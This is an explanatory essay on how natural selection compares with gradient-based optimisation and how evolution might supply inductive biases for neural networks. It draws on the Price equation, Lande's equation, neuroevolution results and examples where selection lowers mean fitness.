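# Evolution as optimisation, and evolving inductive biases for machine learning

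## What do fitness, optimisation and inductive bias mean?

Natural selection is the process by which heritable traits that help organisms reproduce become more common in a population from one generation to the next. In machine learning, people build computer programs that improve with data. Each program contains adjustable numbers, and a training procedure changes them until the program answers a set of examples well. Both processes make many small changes that tend to improve performance, and neither needs a designer who knows the solution in advance. Some engineers have applied this similarity directly by writing programs that breed solutions.

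The comparison is interesting partly because young animals need so little experience. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador pointed out that a colt walks within hours of birth and that spiders are born ready to hunt, whereas engineers had trained one system for answering questions about images on more than ten million labelled examples. He attributes the difference to useful structure that evolution has put into the animal's nervous system before any learning begins. Artificial learners might benefit from a similar start, if there is a practical way to find one.

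### Genomes, selection and drift

A genome is the heritable information that passes from parent to offspring. The phenotype is the organism that develops from it, including its body and behaviour. Selection acts on genomes only through phenotypes. For example, when an owl catches a slow mouse, the mouse's copies of any genes that made it slow are lost too.

New variants arise by mutation, an error in copying the genome. Most mutations do harm or make no difference. In sexual species, recombination then shuffles the parents' genomes, giving offspring new combinations of existing variants. Neither process is directed towards what the organism needs. Selection provides the direction, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* defines it as differential reproduction due to differential fitness within a common environment.

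That definition rests on fitness, which here means the expected number of offspring of a type. If fitness meant the number an organism actually leaves, "the fittest leave the most offspring" would be true by definition and would explain nothing, which is an old objection to Darwin. According to the encyclopedia's entry *Fitness*, most philosophers of biology answer this objection by treating fitness as a propensity, so a fit animal may still die young, just as a fragile glass may never break.

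Chance of this kind often eliminates new mutations, even beneficial ones. *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* (Smith, Doulcier and colleagues, 2026) discusses a result by the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane. In a stable population, each member leaves one surviving offspring on average. If a new mutation raises its carriers' average to 1 + *s*, where *s* is small, it escapes early extinction with a probability of only about 2*s*, under simple assumptions about how offspring numbers vary. A mutation with a one per cent advantage is therefore lost about 98 times in 100.

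A type's expected number of offspring in one generation also doesn't determine how it fares over many. In an example from the *Fitness* entry, one type has two offspring every year, while its rival has one in odd years and three in even years. Both average two, but over each pair of years the first line multiplies by four and the second by three, so the steadier type outgrows its rival. Smith and colleagues therefore distinguish the short-term fitness that a modeller assigns to a type from the long-term outcome that the modeller derives from it. Many models also use relative fitness, a type's fitness divided by the population's average, because that ratio determines how the type's share of the population will change.

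Genetic drift is random change in those shares. It is usually illustrated by a blindfolded person drawing coloured balls from an urn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* traces this illustration to the 1930s. A small draw is less likely than a large one to nearly match the mix of colours in the urn. For example, ten balls from an urn that is half red and half blue split evenly only about one time in four. Small populations drift more for the same reason, and a variant can disappear or take over entirely without being worse or better than the others.

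### Parameters, loss and gradient descent

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple connected units. Its parameters are the numbers that determine its output for each input. Most of them are weights, the strengths of the connections. According to Zador, a fully connected network of *N* units might have *N*² weights but only *N* thresholds.

Training uses a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are, such as the average squared difference between its answers and the correct ones. Optimisation is the search for parameter values that make such a number as low as possible, or as high as possible if it is a score. An optimiser is a procedure that reliably improves the number, even if it never reaches the best value.

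Gradient descent is the standard optimiser for neural networks. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter, and each training step moves every parameter a little way downhill:

new parameters = old parameters − η × gradient

The learning rate η sets the step size. The backpropagation algorithm computes all the slopes efficiently, and the textbook chapter *The Fundamentals of Neuroevolution* attributes much of the success of deep learning (training networks with many layers) to that efficiency.

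Biologists have a matching picture, the fitness landscape, in which height stands for fitness and position for genotype. Selection would then climb where gradient descent goes down. *A unified framework for measuring selection on cellular lineages and traits* cautions that the landscape is often only a metaphor, since the space of genotypes is too vast to construct. A first dictionary between the two fields looks like this:

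| Biology | Machine learning | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Genome | Parameters | The genome may be closer to the learning set-up than to the finished weights |
| Phenotype | The network at work | A body has to develop first; an ordinary network's parameters list its connections outright |
| Fitness | Loss, with the sign reversed | Fitness shifts with rivals and surroundings; an engineer usually fixes the loss |
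| Generation | Training step | A generation tries out many genomes; a step of gradient descent adjusts one set of parameters |
| Drift | Noise from training on small random batches of data | Drift can remove a variant for good; batch noise only jolts the parameters |

### Why a learner needs a bias

The real aim of training is generalisation, which means performing well on examples that were not used in training. A network that has low loss on its training examples but performs poorly on new ones has overfitted.

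Zador illustrates the danger with a puzzle: what comes next after 2, 4, 6, 8? Most people answer 10, which is what a straight line through the points predicts. But a polynomial of degree four has five adjustable coefficients, and four points cannot pin down five numbers. The curve

*f*(*x*) = 2*x* + (4/3)(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3)(*x* − 4)

passes through all four points exactly, because the added term is zero at each of them. At *x* = 5 it gives 42. Changing the factor 4/3 gives any other answer one likes. The data are equally happy with all of these curves, so to speak, and the preference for 10 must come from somewhere else.

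An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer some generalisations over others that fit the data equally well. "Bias" here does not imply prejudice or error. The wording goes back to a 1980 definition by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, which *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) reproduces.

A bias can be a hard restriction, such as allowing only straight lines, or a soft preference. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) recommends keeping the flexible polynomial and adding to the loss a penalty that grows with the order of each coefficient, Σ γ^*j* *w*<sub>*j*</sub>² with γ greater than 1, where *w*<sub>*j*</sub> is the coefficient of *x*^*j*. If γ is 10, the least penalised quartic through the four points predicts about 10.1. Unlike a learner restricted to lines, a learner with this penalty can still bend towards 42 if a fifth data point requires it.

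The "no free lunch" theorems show that no inductive bias suits every problem. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, prove a simple version by counting. Take functions that assign one of 19 outputs to each of 19 inputs, and suppose that a learner has seen the correct output for three inputs. Then 19^16 functions agree with everything seen so far. At any unseen input, exactly one nineteenth of them give each possible output, so every prediction method, averaged over all of them, does as well as a blind guess. For problems with two possible answers, every learner's average accuracy on unseen examples is 50 per cent, so a method that beats chance on some problems must do worse than chance on others.

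The theorem averages over all conceivable problems, nearly all of which are patternless, so it does not prove, as is sometimes claimed, that each problem needs its own specially designed learner. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real data are highly compressible, meaning that a short program can reproduce them, and that neural networks share a general preference for such simple patterns. They rearranged tables of data, such as records of airline delays, into the shape of images and gave them to networks designed for vision. The networks still generalised, with mathematical guarantees better than chance, although the tables had no spatial structure. One broad bias towards simplicity may therefore serve for many tasks, and experiments are needed to measure how much a narrower bias adds.

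### The convolutional network

The standard example of a narrower bias is the convolutional network, which was designed for images. Each unit in a convolutional layer receives input from only a small patch of the image (locality), and the layer applies the same small set of weights to every patch (weight sharing). Weights that detect a vertical stroke in one corner therefore detect it everywhere. The design builds in the assumptions that useful features are local and that they mean the same thing wherever they occur.

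In 1989 Yann LeCun, then at Bell Labs, compared several small networks on handwritten digits, using 320 images for training and 160 for testing. All of them fitted the training images perfectly. A network with one fully connected hidden layer and 3,214 free parameters classified 87.0 per cent of the test images correctly. A network with two convolutional layers and only 1,060 free parameters reached 98.4 per cent. The data favoured the convolutional design, because each drawing appeared in four horizontal positions and being less sensitive to position was bound to help. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, from the same period, states the principle behind the design, which was to have as few free parameters as possible without losing too much computational power.

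Mori and Weber (2026), in *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, calculated how much weight sharing helps in an exactly solvable model. A fixed convolutional network supplies the target outputs, and two other networks are trained to match them. One shares its weights across *P* positions, while the other receives the same patches but has separate weights for each position. When the inputs at different positions are independent, both networks follow the same learning trajectory, but the one with shared weights learns exactly *P* times faster. This advantage can shrink when neighbouring inputs are correlated, as they are in real images. With learning rates tuned to the length of training, the network without sharing has lower error early on, and the convolutional one has lower error later.

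More data can also stand in for a built-in bias, so a good bias helps most when examples are scarce. The vision transformer, a later design, lacks the built-in locality of a convolutional network. It needs between 14 million and 300 million training images to overtake convolutional networks, according to *IBiT* (2025), and convolutional networks still perform better on small, specialised collections. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) quotes the conclusion of the researchers who introduced the vision transformer that "large scale training trumps inductive biases."

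### Evolutionary algorithms and the two loops

Human designers thought of convolution, partly by studying the visual system of animals, where evolution had presumably produced the corresponding wiring. An evolutionary algorithm is an attempt to automate the second route. In its basic form it has four steps:

1. Create a population of genomes, usually at random. Each might be a list of network weights.
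2. Build the phenotype from each genome, test it and record its score, which engineers call its fitness.
3. Select the genomes with better scores as parents.
4. Copy the parents with random mutations, and often with recombination, to make a new population. Return to step 2.

The algorithm needs only scores, so it also works where nobody can compute a gradient. But a score may be only part of fitness in the biologist's sense. In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, networks copy themselves, and their copying errors serve as mutations. A network's accuracy at classifying images determines its expected number of offspring, but some offspring are too garbled to work. The expected number of surviving offspring therefore depends on both accuracy and reliable copying.

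Learning can also be nested inside evolution. Zador describes learning within one animal's lifetime as an inner loop and evolution across generations as an outer loop. The outer loop shapes what the inner loop starts with. In an artificial system, the inner loop is one training run, and the outer loop is any slower process that changes the run's starting point, structure or rules.

A network with a single weight can illustrate this arrangement. Suppose the correct weight is 3 in half of all lifetimes and 5 in the other half, and each lifetime allows one training step, which halves the distance to the correct value. A network born with weight 0 ends up 1.5 or 2.5 away from the target, for an average squared error of 4.25. One born with weight 4 always ends up 0.5 away, for a squared error of 0.25. If the genome consists of the starting weight, and offspring inherit that weight and not the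 trained one, selection will favour genomes near 4. A starting weight of 4 is never correct, but it gives the lowest average error after training, and in that sense the outer loop has found an inductive bias.

It could do so only because the lifetimes had something in common and the genome could capture it. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary infinite population in which each creature computes a fixed function from 19 inputs to 19 outputs. Each day brings one input, and only creatures that return the same number as the input survive. After three days, all survivors are right about three inputs. If the first population contained every possible function in equal proportion, the survival rate on a fourth, new input is still one in nineteen, no better than chance. If simple functions were more common from the start, as they would be among creatures built from simple circuits,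 the survivors do better than chance. Evolution can therefore strengthen a bias, but the first population must already have one.

### Two separate questions

Whether natural selection is an optimiser depends on which quantity it increases, if any, and on how much drift and changing environments interfere. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) makes the strong claim that selection implicitly computes gradients of fitness, and that people class evolution with gradient-free methods more because of a tradition in computing than because of how evolution works.

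Whether imitating natural selection is a good way to find inductive biases is an engineering question. The no-free-lunch theorems show that biases matter but don't provide a method for finding the right ones, as *Meta-Learning Loss Functions for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) observes. Evolutionary search is one option. Alternatives include human insight, gradient-based search and collecting more data, and the choice depends largely on the resources each requires.

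Answering the first question doesn't settle the second. Selection might reliably increase fitness and still be far too slow to copy. Zador attributes its success in nature to quadrillions of individuals living over hundreds of millions of years. And an engineer who sets the score, the population size and the mutation rate can get good results from an evolutionary algorithm even if wild populations maximise nothing.

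## In what sense does natural selection follow a gradient?

Gradient descent changes each parameter by a learning rate times a slope. Natural selection instead changes how common the existing types are, while each organism keeps the genome it was born with. Population genetics still has an equation of the same form, a step size times a slope, but most of it just keeps track of how the mix of types changes.

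### The Price equation

The geneticist George Price published the bookkeeping in 1970. Imagine a population that contains several types. Type *i* makes up a share *q*<sub>*i*</sub> of the parents and has the trait value *z*<sub>*i*</sub>, which might be a body length or a network weight. Let *q*′<sub>*i*</sub> be the share of the next generation that descends from type *i*, and *z*′<sub>*i*</sub> the average trait of those descendants. The mean trait then changes by

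Δ*z̄* = Σ *q*′<sub>*i*</sub> *z*′<sub>*i*</sub> − Σ *q*<sub>*i*</sub> *z*<sub>*i*</sub>

Adding and subtracting Σ *q*′<sub>*i*</sub> *z*<sub>*i*</sub> leaves the total alone but splits it into two parts:

Δ*z̄* = Σ (*q*′<sub>*i*</sub> − *q*<sub>*i*</sub>) *z*<sub>*i*</sub> + Σ *q*′<sub>*i*</sub> (*z*′<sub>*i*</sub> − *z*<sub>*i*</sub>)

The first sum is selection, in which types gain or lose share while their traits stay the same. The second is transmission, the extent to which offspring differ from their parents.

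Now let *w*<sub>*i*</sub> be the factor by which a type's share grows, so that *q*′<sub>*i*</sub> = *w*<sub>*i*</sub> *q*<sub>*i*</sub>. This is relative fitness, except that it records actual growth, luck included. In a population large enough for drift to be negligible the two agree. The average of *w* is always 1, because shares must add up to 1, and the first sum becomes Σ *q*<sub>*i*</sub> (*w*<sub>*i*</sub> − 1) *z*<sub>*i*</sub>. That is the definition of the covariance of *w* and *z*, a measure of how far two quantities vary together. The result is the Price equation:

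Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* Δ*z*)

where E stands for the average over the parents. One more step brings in a slope. The straight line that best fits relative fitness against the trait has the slope Cov(*w*, *z*) / Var(*z*), so

change due to selection = variance of the trait × slope of relative fitness

*The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) calls such expressions notational descriptions of change. They hold for any population whose members vary in the trait, because a best-fitting line exists even when it fits the data poorly.

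If three equally common types have traits 1, 2 and 3, and each leaves as many offspring as its trait value, the mean trait starts at 2. Of every six offspring, one has trait 1, two have trait 2 and three have trait 3, so the new mean is (1 + 4 + 9)/6, or about 2.33, an increase of 1/3. To get the same increase from the formula, we need the variance of the trait, which is 2/3, and the slope of relative fitness. Mean fitness is 2, so the relative fitnesses are 1/2, 1 and 3/2, and relative fitness rises by 1/2 for each unit of the trait. Multiplying the variance by this slope gives 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3.

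Under the same rule, the next generation's mean rises by only 0.24, because the variance has fallen to 5/9 and the slope has fallen to 3/7 as average fitness has risen. Without mutation, the mean approaches 3 but cannot exceed it, since selection cannot produce a type with trait 4. Transmission can also undo the gain. If every offspring's trait were a third of a unit lower than its parent's, the two terms would cancel in the first generation and the mean would stay at 2.

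The fitted line can also miss large changes in the population. If the three types left 1, 4 and 1 offspring, the line would be flat and the mean trait value would not change, but the middle type's share would grow from a third to two thirds.

### Fisher's theorem and Lande's equation

The trait in the Price equation can be relative fitness. The covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance, so selection raises mean relative fitness by an amount equal to the variance in relative fitness. In the example, that variance is 1/6, and mean fitness rises by a sixth, from 2 to 2.33. This is the simplest form of what Ronald Fisher, in 1930, called the fundamental theorem of natural selection.

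Variance is never negative, so selection alone never lowers mean fitness. But the theorem covers only the effect of changes in each type's share of the population, with each type's fitness held fixed. Mean fitness can still fall when mutations, rivals or the environment change those fitnesses. Fisher had sexual species in mind, in which recombination breaks up favourable combinations of genes, so his theorem uses only additive variance, roughly the part that comes from genes acting independently. In asexual species, offspring inherit the whole genome nearly intact, so the distinction between additive and total variance disappears, as Daniel Grimmer notes in *Direct From Darwin*.

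In the 1970s Russell Lande wrote the selection term for many traits at once:

Δ*z̄* = *G* ∇ln *W̄*

Here *z̄* is a list of mean traits and *W̄* is mean fitness. The selection gradient, ∇ln *W̄*, lists the slope of log mean fitness with respect to each mean trait. The logarithm makes these slopes relative, since the slope of ln *W̄* is the slope of *W̄* divided by *W̄*. The covariance matrix, *G*, is a table with the heritable variance of each trait on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of traits elsewhere.

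If the traits follow a normal distribution, the slopes of the fitted line are exactly these gradients. The equation then describes gradient ascent, with a matrix in place of the learning rate η. The population climbs a smoothed fitness landscape, because mean fitness averages over all its members. A dip much narrower than the population's spread barely affects mean fitness.

### A learning rate that differs by direction

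Suppose that beak length and beak depth each have a variance of 1, and that long beaks tend to be deep, with a covariance of 0.8. Selection favours longer and shallower beaks, with slopes of 0.1 for length and −0.05 for depth. Lande's equation gives

change in length = 1 × 0.1 + 0.8 × (−0.05) = 0.06

change in depth = 0.8 × 0.1 + 1 × (−0.05) = 0.03

Beaks become deeper although selection favours shallower ones, because selection also favours longer beaks, and longer beaks tend to be deeper. Gradient ascent with a single learning rate of 1 would have changed length by 0.1 and depth by −0.05. The population still goes uphill overall. Multiplying each trait's change by its slope and adding the results gives an expected gain in relative fitness of 0.0045. No covariance matrix can make this sum negative, but it can be zero, because a population does not move where it has no variation, however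 steep the slope.

Otwinowski and LaMont (2019), in *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection*, relate this matrix to the natural gradient, which Shun-ichi Amari developed for machine learning. An ordinary gradient points in the direction that raises the score most for a given distance in parameter values. But the same distance can change a distribution a little or a lot. If the mean of a normal distribution shifts by 1, the old and new distributions are almost the same when the standard deviation is 10, and hardly overlap when it is 0.1. The natural gradient measures distance by how much the distribution changes, using a matrix called the Fisher information. For the mean of a normal distribution, the Fisher information is the inverse of the covariance matrix. A natural-gradient step is therefore the covariance matrix times the ordinary gradient, which is Lande's equation.

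The shares of the types also follow a natural gradient, and this result doesn't assume a normal distribution. Frank adds that, among all changes in the shares that are equally long by this measure, selection makes the one that raises mean fitness most. This is a narrow kind of optimality, because it takes the existing variation as given and applies to only one step.

Newton's method, an older technique, also uses the curvature of the landscape. It fits a parabola at the current position and jumps to the top. Otwinowski and LaMont follow a normally distributed population through a period *t* of selection, with fixed fitnesses and no mutation or drift. For one trait with starting variance *V*, the mean moves by

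*g* / (1/(*tV*) + *c*)

where *g* is the slope of fitness at the starting mean and *c* is the curvature, the rate at which the slope declines. (Fitness here is a growth rate, which corresponds to the logarithm of offspring number.) When *t* is small, the term 1/(*tV*) dominates and the step is close to *tVg*, as in Lande's equation. When *t* is large, that term vanishes and the step approaches *g*/*c*, which is Newton's jump to the summit. For example, let the peak be 10 units away, with *V* = 1, *c* = 1 and *g* = 10. The mean moves 0.91 units for *t* = 0.1, 5 units for *t* = 1 and 9 units for *t* = 9.

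The Newton limit breaks down easily, however. Selection in this model creates no new types, so the population can reach the peak only if some of its members were already there. The peak in the example is ten standard deviations from the starting mean, but in a normally distributed population of a million, the most extreme member is usually only about five away. Otwinowski and LaMont point out that strong selection leaves few types with a sizeable share of the population. The population is then no longer close to normal, and the formula fails even on a perfectly parabolic landscape. They find that an intermediate strength of selection gives the most information about the curvature.

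Engineers can avoid this loss of variation. CMA-ES, a widely used evolution strategy, draws its candidates from a normal distribution and reshapes that distribution after each round, keeping it wide in directions where fitness changes gradually and narrow in directions where it curves sharply. Frank observes that a natural population loses variation fastest where selection is strongest. Mutation may then take a long time to restore it, and because mutation is blind, it cannot favour directions that worked before, as CMA-ES does.

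### Frank's law

Frank argues that nearly all these procedures share one form:

change = metric × force + bias + noise

The force is usually the slope of performance. The metric is a matrix that stretches or shrinks the step in each direction. Bias is directed change that does not come from the current slope, and is unrelated to inductive bias. Noise averages to zero. Frank derives the product of the metric and the force from the selection part of the Price equation and the bias from the transmission part, then adds the noise. The same scheme covers Bayesian updating, in which evidence raises the probability of some hypotheses and lowers that of others.

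| Process | Metric | Force | Bias and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Covariance matrix of the traits | Slopes of relative fitness | Changes in transmission; drift |
| Gradient descent | One learning rate for all directions | Gradient | None |
| Stochastic gradient descent | One learning rate for all directions | Gradient | Noise from training on small random batches |
| Newton's method | Inverse of the curvature | Gradient | None |
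| Adam, a standard optimiser for neural networks | A separate rate for each parameter, lower where recent gradients were large | Gradient | Momentum, a push from past gradients; batch noise |

Frank describes the law as "simply a notational partition of change into specific parts" and writes that it "is not an empirical hypothesis". No experiment could refute it, because any change can be divided this way. The law is useful for comparing the two fields. For instance, it shows that a natural population's metric is whatever variation the population happens to contain, whereas an engineer chooses the metric.

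Grimmer objects that the law is "taxonomic rather than generative". It classifies Adam alongside natural selection, but it does not show whether any population could behave like Adam, or which kind of reproduction and mortality would make it do so. Frank also adds the noise to complete the equation rather than deriving it from genetic drift. The objection is sound, and Frank concedes much of it when describing the law. Showing that evolution behaves like a particular optimiser requires deriving that optimiser from a model of mutation and survival.

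### Deriving the gradient from mutation and selection

The simplest such derivation relies on symmetry. Suppose a genome is a list of continuous numbers, and each parent produces one exact copy of itself and one mutant. The mutation is tiny and equally likely to point in any direction. One of the two offspring becomes the next parent, with the fitter one more likely to be chosen. Fitness is a fixed function of the genome and is approximately linear over such a short distance, so a mutation's chance of survival depends only on how much it raises or lowers fitness. Movements perpendicular to the gradient cancel on average, while mutations that raise fitness survive more often than those that lower it, so the average step points along the gradient.

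A whole population can take the place of the single parent if mutations are so rare that each one either spreads to everyone or disappears before the next arises. Suppose mutations change a trait by +0.01 or −0.01 equally often, and relative fitness rises by 1 for each unit of the trait. Half of the mutations then carry an advantage of 0.01, and by Haldane's result about 2 per cent of those spread to everyone. In a large population the harmful ones almost never do. About 99 per cent of all mutations therefore disappear, but the average step per mutation is still 1/2 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0001, which is the variance of the mutations (0.01²) times the slope.

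This argument establishes the direction of the average step but does not fully reproduce stochastic gradient descent. The length of the step depends on the survival rule, and the noise is different. In stochastic gradient descent, the noise from random batches tends to be correlated between weights that respond to the same training examples, whereas mutations that are equally likely in all directions have no such correlations.

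Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, calculated both the average step and the noise for a specific rule. The rule changes every parameter of one network by an independent random amount with variance σ². It keeps the mutant if the loss falls. If the loss rises by Δ*U*, it keeps the mutant with probability e^(−βΔ*U*), so a larger β means stricter selection. In the limit of tiny mutations, the average step is that of gradient descent with learning rate βσ²/2, and the noise has variance σ² for each parameter. If β is infinite, the rule rejects every mutation that raises the loss. The average step then still points down the gradient, but its length is fixed at σ/√(2π), about 0.4σ, however steep the slope is.

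The group checked the infinite-β result by training networks to reproduce a sine wave. One network had eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters. Averaging over 100 evolutionary runs gave essentially the same network as gradient descent, parameter by parameter. The two no longer matched when mutations were larger.

Single runs look quite different from the average, as the formulas imply. In the network with 7,489 parameters, each attempted mutation moves the network 0.4σ down the gradient on average, plus a random movement of typically about 61σ, nearly all of it perpendicular to the gradient. If the gradient kept its direction, the steady movement would take more than 20,000 attempts to add up to as much as the random movement. An engineer can recover the gradient path by averaging many runs, but this isn't possible for a species, which has only one history.

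Grimmer calls this result "scientifically inert" for biologists, because the acceptance rule comes from statistical physics and β is an inverse temperature. This criticism concerns biological relevance and doesn't affect the mathematics. The result shows that a gradient can emerge without a population, from one network and a rule for keeping or discarding changes.

*Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* (Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, 2023) builds on a model from population genetics, in which the biologists John Gillespie and Allen Orr described adaptation as a series of mutations that spread one at a time. The model requires strong selection and rare mutation, and the paper also assumes a single copy of each gene. The corresponding algorithm tries random changes to a network's parameters and keeps the best. On a smooth landscape with a non-zero slope, its step converges on average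 to that of stochastic gradient descent as the number of mutants grows without limit and the steps become very small.

The condition on the number of mutants is hard to meet when there are many parameters. Kucharavy and colleagues give a formula for the chance that a random direction lies within a certain angle of the gradient. For an angle of 45 degrees, the chance is one in four with two parameters, about one in seven with three, and less than one in 10^16 with 100. They argue that an infinite population is unnecessary in practice, since noise often helps training, and they tested such algorithms on handwritten digits. The theorem also fits an engineered search better than it fits nature. In a natural population with rare mutations, selection acts on mutants one by one as they arise, not on the best of an enormous sample.

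### Grimmer's lineages

*Direct From Darwin* follows a whole distribution of genomes, so it doesn't need to search for a best mutant. It models a large asexual population. In each generation, selection multiplies every genome's share of the population by its fitness, and mutation then spreads the offspring out with variance μ² in every direction. The model allows fitness to change between generations, but not to depend on how common other genomes are.

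As long as the descendants of one individual form a narrow normal distribution with variance *V*, selection moves their mean by *V* times the gradient of log fitness each generation, and mutation adds μ² to *V*. *V* is therefore the lineage's learning rate. The founder has no variance, so selection has no effect at first. Its offspring have variance μ², their offspring have roughly 2μ², and the learning rate grows with each generation.

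Eventually the lineage spreads too widely for the formula. Grimmer then continues with a randomly chosen, narrower part of it. The mean of this part differs from the mean of the whole by chance, and that difference is genetic drift. Its size follows from a familiar fact about variances. The variance of people's heights equals the variance within groups plus the variance between the groups' averages, so whatever variance disappears inside the chosen part must reappear as random movement of its mean. When the landscape's curvature is slight, this gives the noise relation

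*W* = μ² − (*V*<sub>next</sub> − *V*)

where *W* is the variance of the drift. Suppose that μ² is 0.01. A lineage with constant variance drifts with variance 0.01 per generation. If *V* shrinks from 0.05 to 0.03, the drift variance rises to 0.03. And since *W* cannot be negative, *V* cannot grow by more than 0.01 in a generation. In machine-learning terms, lowering the learning rate adds noise, and the learning rate can rise only as fast as mutation supplies variation.

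With noise of this form, stochastic gradient descent is a valid simulation of such a lineage, and its varying gradients correspond to a changing environment. If the chosen part is wider in some directions than others, the update approximates the natural gradient or Newton's method. Where curvature is too strong to ignore, Otwinowski and LaMont's formula with *t* = 1 gives the average step exactly.

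Adam has to be altered to fit. Its momentum keeps parameters moving in the direction of past gradients even where the current gradient is zero, but selection cannot move a population where there is no slope. In the altered version, past gradients add variance along the direction of earlier progress, so they can amplify present selection but cannot replace it. Grimmer also had to stop the step sizes from depending on the current gradient and replace ordinary noise with the kind that the relation requires. Both Adam and the altered version climbed a narrow, curving ridge that is a common test for optimisers, whereas plain noisy gradient ascent mostly wandered. This single test with two parameters is weak evidence of how the altered optimiser would train a large network.

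The assumptions of the four derivations compare as follows.

| Derivation | What evolves | Rule of selection | Limit required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry argument | One parent at a time | The fitter of two offspring is more likely to survive | Vanishingly small mutations |
| Whitelam and colleagues | One network | Harmful mutants survive with a probability taken from physics | Vanishingly small mutations |
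| Kucharavy and colleagues | One network and its mutants | The best mutant wins | Unlimited mutants, very small steps |
| *Direct From Darwin* | A normally distributed asexual lineage | Reproduction in proportion to fitness | Small variance compared with the landscape's curvature |

All four work with continuous genomes, although DNA is a string of discrete letters. Grimmer replies that the mathematics of quantitative traits has always been continuous. This is a reasonable defence for body length, but less so for a mutation that disables a gene. None of the four includes sexual recombination or lets a genome's fitness depend on competing genomes. The Price equation has neither restriction, but it needs the fitnesses as input before it can predict anything.

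*Geometric framework for biological evolution* (Vanchurin, 2026) also treats the covariance matrix as the metric and Lande's equation as gradient ascent. In this framework, which learning algorithm evolution resembles depends on how the metric is related to the covariance of the noise. One relation corresponds to stochastic gradient descent, another to the natural gradient, and an intermediate one to optimisers such as Adam. Which relation holds is an empirical question. Biologists have measured the covariance of traits extensively, but according to Vanchurin nobody has directly measured the covariance of the noise.

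### Moving along a gradient without computing it

Backpropagation calculates a slope for every parameter before the parameters change, but selection has no such step. In the example with mutations of +0.01 and −0.01, half of all mutations reduce fitness, and no organism contains a record of which direction increases it. The population moves uphill on average because carriers of the harmful mutations leave fewer descendants. A biologist can work out the slope afterwards from the numbers of offspring.

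Offspring numbers carry information about the slope, so Grimmer's claim that selection implicitly computes gradients is defensible if "computes" means only that the result matches what a calculation would give. But the population does not store the gradient in a form that another process could use. An engineer can store a calculated gradient, average it with earlier ones and apply it later. This lets the Adam optimiser keep moving in the direction of earlier gradients across flat ground, where a population can only spread out at random.

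Even the gradient in *Direct From Darwin* depends on how the modeller groups the organisms. The modeller chooses which part of a lineage to follow, and Grimmer sees no general reason for natural variation to have the shape that would suit Newton's method or any other optimiser. At one extreme, the modeller can follow a single individual in each generation. Each lineage is then a random walk with no gradient, and weighting the lineages by their number of descendants recovers exactly the same evolving population.

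## When does natural selection fail to optimise?

Selection works like hill climbing when each genome has a fixed fitness and offspring inherit the genome intact. Many populations meet neither condition. In some of them, mean fitness falls for generations even though the fitter types spread.

### A game in which fitness falls

Fitness is frequency-dependent when it changes with how common each type is. The prisoner's dilemma, a standard game in which two players can each cooperate or defect, is a simple case. Suppose that two cooperators who meet leave 3 offspring each, and two defectors leave 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector leaves 4 and the cooperator none. Pairs form at random, and offspring behave like their parent. *An optimal strategy to solve the Prisoner’s Dilemma* calculates fitness in such games by weighting each payoff by the chance of meeting that kind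 of opponent. If *x* is the share of cooperators, this gives

fitness of a cooperator = 3*x*

fitness of a defector = 4*x* + (1 − *x*) = 1 + 3*x*

mean fitness = 1 + 2*x*

A defector always has one more offspring than a cooperator, so defectors take over. As the cooperators disappear, mean fitness falls from 3 to 1. If one individual in ten defects at the start, this takes little more than ten generations:

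| Generation | Share of cooperators | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 2.80 |
| 2 | 83% | 2.65 |
| 4 | 70% | 2.40 |
| 6 | 51% | 2.02 |
| 8 | 25% | 1.50 |
| 10 | 4% | 1.08 |

The biologists Turner and Chao found a real case in φ6, a virus that infects bacteria. They grew it for 250 generations with about five viruses infecting each cell. According to *Experimental Demonstration of the Prisoner’s Dilemma*, the evolved strain had roughly a twofold advantage over its ancestor when rare and a smaller one when common. But a pure population of the evolved strain was less fit than a pure population of the ancestor. The evolved strain seems to have been better at using resources that the ancestor produced inside the cell, and worse at producing them.

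Frequency dependence can also raise fitness, or raise it and then lower it. *How frequency‐dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation and evolutionary rescue* (Svensson and Connallon, 2018) describes a type A that does well only while it is rare. Let its fitness be 10 − 4*p*, where *p* is its share of the population, and let its rival's fitness always be 8. Type A spreads until *p* is 0.5 and both types have a fitness of 8. Along the way, mean fitness rises from 8 to 8.25 and then falls back to 8, so the population ends no fitter than before A appeared.

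### Genes that work well only together

Mean fitness can fall even if every genome's fitness is fixed. *The Effect of Epistasis in the Standard Two-Locus Model* (Deakin, 1973) lists three results from Patrick Moran's 1964 study of the standard model of two genes in a sexual population. The frequencies of the gene variants do not determine mean fitness, the population can come to rest away from any fitness peak, and mean fitness can fall from one generation to the next.

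A simplified example, in which each individual has one copy of each gene, shows how mean fitness can fall. One gene has the variants A and a, and the other has B and b. The genomes AB and ab have a fitness of 2, while the mixed genomes Ab and aB have a fitness of 1. Biologists call this kind of interaction between genes epistasis. The population starts as half AB and half ab, with a mean fitness of 2. Mates pair at random, and offspring take each gene from either parent with equal chance. Half of all matings are between AB and ab, and half of their offspring are mixed. A quarter of the next generation is therefore mixed, and mean fitness drops to 1.75.

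Selection now acts against the mixed genomes and, on its own, would cut their share from a quarter to a seventh and raise mean fitness to 1.86. But recombination then breaks up so many good combinations that mean fitness ends at 1.68. All four gene variants stay at 50 per cent throughout. The decline in this example would not last, because any small excess of AB or ab would eventually let that genome take over.

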